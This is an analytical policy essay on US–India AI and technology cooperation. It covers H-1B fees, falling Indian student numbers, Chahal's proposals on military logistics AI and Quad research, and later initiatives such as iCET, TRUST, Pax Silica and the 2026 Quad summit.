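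A federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the $100,000 H-1B visa fee was an unlawful tax that Congress had not authorised (Scroll.in, *Donald Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee is unlawful, US judge rules*, 2026). In July an appeals court refused to revive it (Deccan Chronicle, *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*, 2026). Another judge had rejected a separate challenge from a business group. Trump renewed the fee in September anyway and added further restrictions on hiring skilled foreigners (Anderson, *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders*, 2026).

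The Department of Homeland Security has also proposed a permanent fee of $103,265, which it could make final by the end of 2026. This could hurt the route Chahal describes more than the 2025 order did. That order did not apply to people already in the United States on student visas, so it mainly affected workers whom companies recruited directly from India. The new fee would apply to every petition that counts towards the annual cap of 85,000 visas, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed rule imposing $103K fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions* (2026). That would seem to include those for Indians who have just finished American degrees.

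Universities are exempt from the cap and could still hire foreign researchers without paying the fee. A large AI company could probably afford the fee for someone it badly wanted, but many start-ups could not. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, warns that demand could fall so far that some of the 85,000 visas would go unused.

Indians already faced long waits for green cards before Trump returned to office. In one common category for people with advanced degrees, Indians whose applications came up for review in November 2010 had waited at least four years. By November 2022 the minimum was 11 years, while Chinese applicants still waited about four. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, projected that Indians who joined the queue in 2018 would wait 54 years. CSET notes that applicants cannot switch jobs while they wait. This must prevent some of them from founding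 companies, which Chahal counts among the benefits of migration.

The number of Indian students in the United States has started to fall. Open Doors, the annual survey by the Institute of International Education, counts enrolled students and people in Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets foreign graduates work temporarily in their field. The table's 2025–26 figures and rates of change come from Prokerala's *Indian student numbers in US fall 6.5 pc* (2026), and the two approximate figures are calculated from them.

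| Indians in the United States | 2024–25 | 2025–26 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate students | 177,892 | 116,609 | −34.4% |
| Undergraduates | about 40,200 | 39,711 | −1.1% |
| OPT participants | about 143,700 | 182,201 | +26.8% |
| Total, including a few others | 363,019 | 339,435 | −6.5% |

The total understates the decline because more than half of the Indians counted as students are in OPT. Many of them have completed their degrees and are working, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Indian Graduate Enrolment in US Falls 34%* (2026). Excluding everyone in OPT, the number of Indians enrolled fell from about 219,300 to 157,200, or 28%. Enrolment from all countries fell by 9%, according to Sunil's *US international student enrollment drops 9%; Indian admissions also decline* (2026). The number of Indians in OPT will probably fall too, once today's smaller classes graduate.

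India has overtaken China as the largest source of foreign students since Chahal wrote her essay, and it still holds that position. More recent government data show a similar decline. IANS's *Indian students in US fall 13.5 pc to 317,000* (2026) reports 316,893 active Indian students, 13.5% fewer than a year earlier.

The sharpest fall was among master's students, whose number across all countries dropped by 22% in the Open Doors survey, while the number of doctoral students rose by 3%. If Indians followed the same pattern, the United States is losing many future engineers but still attracting future researchers. That would be close to the worst combination for India, which has too many engineers and most needs to keep its researchers.

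The fall in student numbers will also test Chahal's claim about jobs. There were about 61,000 fewer Indian graduate students in the United States in 2025–26 than a year earlier. If she is right, India will struggle to find suitable work for the people who would have filled those places. If Indian companies hire them easily, the country could have kept more of its graduates than she thought. The test will be imperfect, since some will study in other countries and AI is changing the demand for programmers.

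## Proposals for bilateral, military and Quad cooperation

If fewer Indians study and work in the United States, the two countries will have to rely more on their governments, armed forces and universities to cooperate on AI. Chahal and her co-authors made proposals for all three in 2021 and 2022.

### Advice to both governments

Chahal and colleagues end their 2021 report by advising the United States to help Indian innovators get more computing power and to help strengthen Indian higher education. They want more joint research and hope USIAI can tackle the obstacles that researchers face. They advise India to protect patents better and reduce court delays. As in Chahal's later essay, they also call for better contract enforcement and for talks on data rules. They want companies and other groups to join these talks.

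Compute and doctoral training were two of India's biggest weaknesses in the data, so American help with them makes sense. But the proposal leaves open who would pay and what form the help would take. Chips in an Indian data centre, for example, are much harder to take back than rented cloud time, which an American company can cut off overnight.

Help for universities may have been more useful than more American chips, which would have added to what India was already buying. The Carnegie Endowment argued in February 2025 that India had in practice concentrated on hardware and, to some extent, on models for Indian languages, while neglecting data, talent and research.

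The patent advice would also benefit American companies. Non-residents filed about 68% of patents in India in 2017–18, and Americans filed 31.5% of those, or about 21% of the total. These figures cover all technologies, but they suggest Washington would have its own reasons to support the reform.

The paper is probably too optimistic about data. It calls American and Indian alignment on AI "clear" because both countries promise safe and reliable systems in their national strategies. Two governments can agree on that and still disagree about whether a bank may store its Indian customers' records in the United States.

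### Why start with military logistics?

In *A Roadmap For India-US Military AI Collaboration*, a 2021 essay that South Asian Voices republished from 9DashLine, Chahal suggests that the Indian and US armed forces begin their AI collaboration with logistics, which includes supplying, moving and repairing what they use.

Chahal's main example is predictive maintenance. Engineers train a model on past maintenance records to recognise patterns that tend to come before a breakdown, so mechanics can act before the part fails. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was already using machine learning to improve reports on the condition of H-60 helicopters, and India's military had begun to digitise its inventory.

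Chahal gives three reasons for starting here. First, the technology is within reach because armed forces can adapt much of it from private companies and test it away from combat. Second, India had bought American Apache and Seahawk helicopters, so both countries maintain some of the same aircraft. Third, the Seahawk is an especially good candidate because it belongs to the H-60 family.

Her second reason is that the academics and activists in both countries who have called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons are less likely to object to software that schedules repairs. Her third is that India worries about supplying its troops in a war with China and Pakistan at once, while the United States would have to sustain its forces far from home. Chahal overstates the American problem when she writes that the United States has "no local shore bases" in the Indo-Pacific. It has large ones in Japan,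 South Korea and Guam, though her point is more accurate for the Indian Ocean.

Both countries also have broader incentives to cooperate. The United States wants a counterweight to China and has fewer formal arrangements for scientific cooperation in the Indo-Pacific than in Europe. India wants American support and investment for its defence technology, as China invests in military AI and expands its presence at sea and along its border with India.

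Chahal acknowledges several barriers to cooperation. The two militaries use different equipment and store data differently. India wants control over its data and wants to make its own weapons, while the United States is reluctant to transfer technology that gives it an advantage. Both countries also want to build new technology at home.

Cooperation on logistics avoids the dispute over autonomous weapons but still raises one over data sharing. Maintenance records show how many helicopters can fly and which parts are scarce, which would be useful to an enemy. India may not want to share these records, and the United States may not want to reveal the weaknesses of aircraft it also flies.

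India would probably gain more from the exchange. In 2020 it ordered only 24 Seahawks and, for its army, six Apaches. Fleets that small produce few breakdowns for a model to learn from, so American records would help India a lot, but it has less to offer in return. Much of India's other equipment is Russian, so the aircraft it has in common with the US are only a small part of what its forces must maintain.

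Chahal suggests including AI logistics tools in joint exercises such as Yudh Abhyas and Malabar, bringing India into the Pentagon's AI Partnership for Defense, and funding joint research. The exercises seem the best of these proposals because they would test the tools in conditions their designers did not expect, without requiring participants to have permanent access to each other's data. Her case for joint research is weaker. She cites the large number of papers that Indian and American AI researchers write together, but these are mostly open academic work and provide little evidence about whether the two militaries would share records.

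Stanford FSI's *Towards Meaningful Quad Cooperation on Intelligence* goes further, recommending that the Quad develop AI tools for intelligence work, but it acknowledges that India has no trusted systems or habits of sharing with its partners. That may be why Chahal might want to start small, since repairing helicopters together could build some of those habits.

The US and Indian governments had already done much of the groundwork. The Carnegie Endowment lists agreements signed between 2016 and 2023 on military logistics, secure communications and geospatial intelligence, as well as a 2019 annex on industrial security. In April 2022 the two governments planned their first defence dialogue on AI. This is close in spirit to Chahal's essay, but India does not seem to have joined the AI Partnership for Defense, and it is unclear whether the exercises have included AI logistics tools.

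### Joint research and investment in the Quad

In May 2022 Chahal, Ngor Luong, Abdulla and Margarita Konaev widened the question to the four Quad countries in *Quad AI*, a CSET report. They counted internationally co-authored AI papers from 2010 to 2020 and investment deals in AI companies from 2010 to 2021, both among Quad members and between each member and China.

The four Quad countries produced nearly 650,000 AI papers, more than the European Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) combined. Most of the collaboration among them involved the United States. American researchers contributed to 22% of India's internationally co-authored papers and 19% of Australia's and Japan's, according to CSET's *Summary of Quad AI*. Australia, India and Japan each wrote no more than 4% of their internationally co-authored papers with either of the other two.

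Investment followed a similar pattern. The United States was the largest foreign investor in AI companies in all three countries, which invested little in one another. The most active pair was Japan and India, mostly through Japanese investment in India.

China was the top research partner of the United States and the second-largest partner of the other three Quad members. American researchers collaborated more with China than with those three countries combined. The 2021 report's figures are consistent with this. Americans wrote only about as many AI papers with Japanese colleagues as with Indian ones, so they would have had to write nearly 28,000 with Australians for the three countries' combined total to match China's.

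The 22% figure for India is harder to reconcile with the 2021 report, in which about 40% of Indian papers with a foreign co-author had an American one. One extra year of data could not cause such a large drop. The two reports probably counted papers or partnerships differently, so the figures are not evidence that India and the United States were collaborating less on research.

The low rates among the other three members also need a benchmark, because small research communities offer fewer potential partners. India wrote 84,384 of the roughly 1.95 million AI papers in the 2021 report's data, and Japan and Australia each wrote fewer than India. Neither can therefore have produced more than this share of the papers from outside India:

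84,384 ÷ (1,952,800 − 84,384) = 4.5%

If Indian researchers chose foreign partners in proportion to each country's published output, fewer than 4.5% of those partners would be Japanese. A share of 3% or 4% would be unremarkable, although 1% would probably be low. This test is crude because a paper can have authors from several countries. Still, much of the pattern may come from the size of American and Chinese research, which a Quad working group can do little to change.

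### What the Quad report recommends

Chahal and her co-authors want the Quad to strengthen direct ties among Australia, India and Japan. They suggest joint projects on shared concerns such as climate change and disaster management, using each country's research strengths. They also recommend making it easier for member countries to invest in one another's technology companies, while coordinating export controls and the screening of foreign investment.

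Luong and Chahal's other recommendation is joint research on privacy-preserving machine learning, an idea they develop in their June 2022 CFR article, *The Future of the Quad's Technology Cooperation Hangs in the Balance*. These techniques let people learn from data without exposing the personal details in it. In federated learning, for example, hospitals in Delhi and Osaka could each train a copy of the same model on their own patients' records. They would send only the changes in the model to a central server, which would average them and return an improved version.

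The records never leave the hospitals, so this method suits a country that wants to keep its data at home. It might also help with the helicopters. However, an attacker can sometimes reconstruct parts of the records from the changes in the model. Engineers can add noise to prevent this, but that usually makes the model less accurate. The partners would also have to agree on who owns the finished model.

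Luong and Chahal see three main barriers to cooperation in the Quad. The members have different data-sharing laws and different geopolitical priorities, as India showed when it declined to join sanctions on Russia over the invasion of Ukraine. All four also have large economic ties with China. Luong and Chahal think groups like the Quad work best when coordination is easy and the likely payoff is high, which is a good argument for starting with a few technical projects.

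### Would closer ties reduce dependence on China?

The report says more research and investment among Australia, India and Japan would help reduce dependence on Chinese technology and markets, a claim that counts of joint papers can't establish.

A country depends on China to the extent that it would suffer if China withdrew something the country couldn't replace. A joint paper shows only that some researchers found it worthwhile to work together, not which of them contributed the key idea or whether the others could have managed alone. Anyone can usually read the result anyway.

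New partnerships also need not replace old ones. Suppose India writes 1,000 international papers, of which 100 have Chinese co-authors and 35 have Japanese ones. If India doubles its papers with Japan to 70 and changes nothing else, it will still write 100 with China, and their share of the total will fall only from 10% to 9.7%.

Luong and Chahal concede part of this point, writing that research and finance often operate separately from national security and that countries have much to gain from open science. Their worries about intellectual property theft and research security are reasonable, but these risks come from working with China, and working more with Japan does not remove them.

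The investment data are somewhat more relevant, since a company that loses its main investor may fail, but they leave out most of what a country buys from China. A better study would list the minerals, components and equipment that AI companies need, and estimate how long it would take to replace a Chinese supplier of each. In October 2026, the Quad's foreign ministers promised a similar effort to look for chokepoints in chip and AI supply chains before they caused disruption.

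### From iCET to Pax Silica

American and Indian leaders announced iCET, their initiative on critical and emerging technology, in May 2022, the same month CSET published *Quad AI*. The two national security advisers launched it in January 2023. It covered AI, chips, quantum computing, space and defence, and gave the two governments the regular technology talks that the 2021 report had recommended.

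There is no evidence that Chahal's work caused this. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence proposed a US–India technology alliance in October 2020, before she published any of these proposals.

The US and Indian governments adopted Chahal's call for joint research on a small scale, announcing a $2 million grant programme for AI and quantum technologies in June 2023. India also relaxed its position on data, mainly through its own legislation. Its 2023 data protection law lets companies send personal data abroad unless the government restricts transfers to a particular country, although the government can still require large data holders to keep some kinds of data in India.

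For a while, American policy on compute was the opposite of what Chahal and colleagues had recommended. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips. Australia and Japan were among the 18 allies that could buy freely. India was in the middle group, with a default limit of about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027 and exceptions for approved data-centre operators. India's public pool of GPUs alone has since grown to more than three-quarters of that number, though not all of its chips are equally powerful.

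India had reason to expect better treatment under the chip rule. Carnegie notes that in 2018 the United States gave India a trade status that allows licence-free access to many advanced technologies with both civilian and military uses. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply with it.

By then Trump and Modi had launched TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology), which took over much of iCET's agenda. They promised a plan to speed up building American AI infrastructure in India, including its financing and power supply. This is closer to the help with compute that the 2021 report proposed, but much of the money has come from companies. For example, Google announced in October 2025 that it would invest $15 billion in an AI hub in Visakhapatnam.

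A trade dispute soon damaged the relationship. In August 2025 Trump raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50%, half of it as a penalty for India's purchases of Russian oil. Technology cooperation continued, and in February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to chips. The Quad report favoured similar coordination on supply, but with a different set of countries.

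The think tanks SCSP and ORF America have proposed a compact in which the United States and India would invest together in India's computing infrastructure and help to design it. The two countries would also conduct joint research in areas including health, defence and disaster response.

American help for Indian universities has made the least visible progress. It takes a long time, costs a lot, and produces little that a president can announce at a summit.

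### The Quad in late 2026

The Quad adopted one of the 2022 recommendations fairly directly. In 2023 its leaders announced AI-ENGAGE, a joint research programme on AI and robotics for farming, and a year later they offered more than $7.5 million for it. The programme brings together science agencies from all four countries to work on a shared problem, much as Chahal and her co-authors had suggested.

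The tariff dispute then stopped the leaders from meeting. India was due to host a summit in 2025, but it never took place, according to Business Standard's *Quad summit reassures India but leaves its strategic role uncertain* (2026). The foreign ministers still met five times between January 2025 and the leaders' meeting in Manila on 17 November 2026, according to Business Standard's *Quad taking Indo-Pacific security more seriously now, say analysts* (2026).

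AI was on the agenda again. In Atlanta on 31 October, the foreign ministers had said they intended to provide more than $85 million to expand access to trusted technology, partly through a "Quad SI Accelerator". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for what the other three governments call AI.) The leaders affirmed the accelerator in Manila. Jha (2026) points out in *Quad unveils AI, minerals and maritime plans (Ld)* that the ministers did not say how much each country would pay or how they would distribute the money.

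The accelerator is also for the whole Indo-Pacific. It may help a ministry in Fiji or Vietnam use American AI, but it won't necessarily lead a laboratory in Bengaluru to work with one in Melbourne. The business leaders' forum planned for Mumbai is more likely to strengthen ties among Quad members, at least in investment.

Most of the Manila agenda concerned security at sea, undersea cables, cyber threats and terrorism. The leaders called the Quad "a partnership of action" in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Quad Leaders' Summit Joint Press Release* (2026). But a Business Standard editorial noted that most of the announcements referred to existing projects. It called the Quad a "tactical instrument" for the United States and observed that Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin two days later.

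### Is India a good partner against China?

A sceptic could accept Chahal's claims about Indian engineers and still doubt that India would help the United States much in a confrontation with China. India has no treaty obligation to fight over Taiwan. It kept buying Russian oil despite heavy American pressure, and its long land border with China gives it good reason to avoid a war.

Lalwani points out in *U.S.-India Divergence and Convergence* that the United States spends ten times as much on defence as India, and about twice as much as a share of GDP. India has historically preferred to spend on domestic development. Better logistics software would help its forces get more from a limited budget, but would not close a gap of that size.

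This is a strong objection to treating India as a substitute for a treaty ally, but a weaker one to most of Chahal's proposals, which would be useful even if India stayed out of a war. A shared maintenance model saves money in peacetime, and a chip factory in Gujarat gives American companies another supplier regardless of India's position on Taiwan.

India has reasons to doubt the United States as well. Since 2025 it has faced high tariffs and new visa fees, and Washington has sent mixed signals about the region. In June 2026 the Pentagon dropped "Indo" from the name of its Indo-Pacific Command, while the State Department continued to call the Quad a priority. Ken Moriyasu of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Business Standard that India should not "overread any Quad statement", because it represents the State Department but "certainly not the Pentagon". If he is right, India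 would be unwise to depend on American goodwill for its computing or its armed forces, and it will probably keep its own facilities and other suppliers even as it cooperates more.
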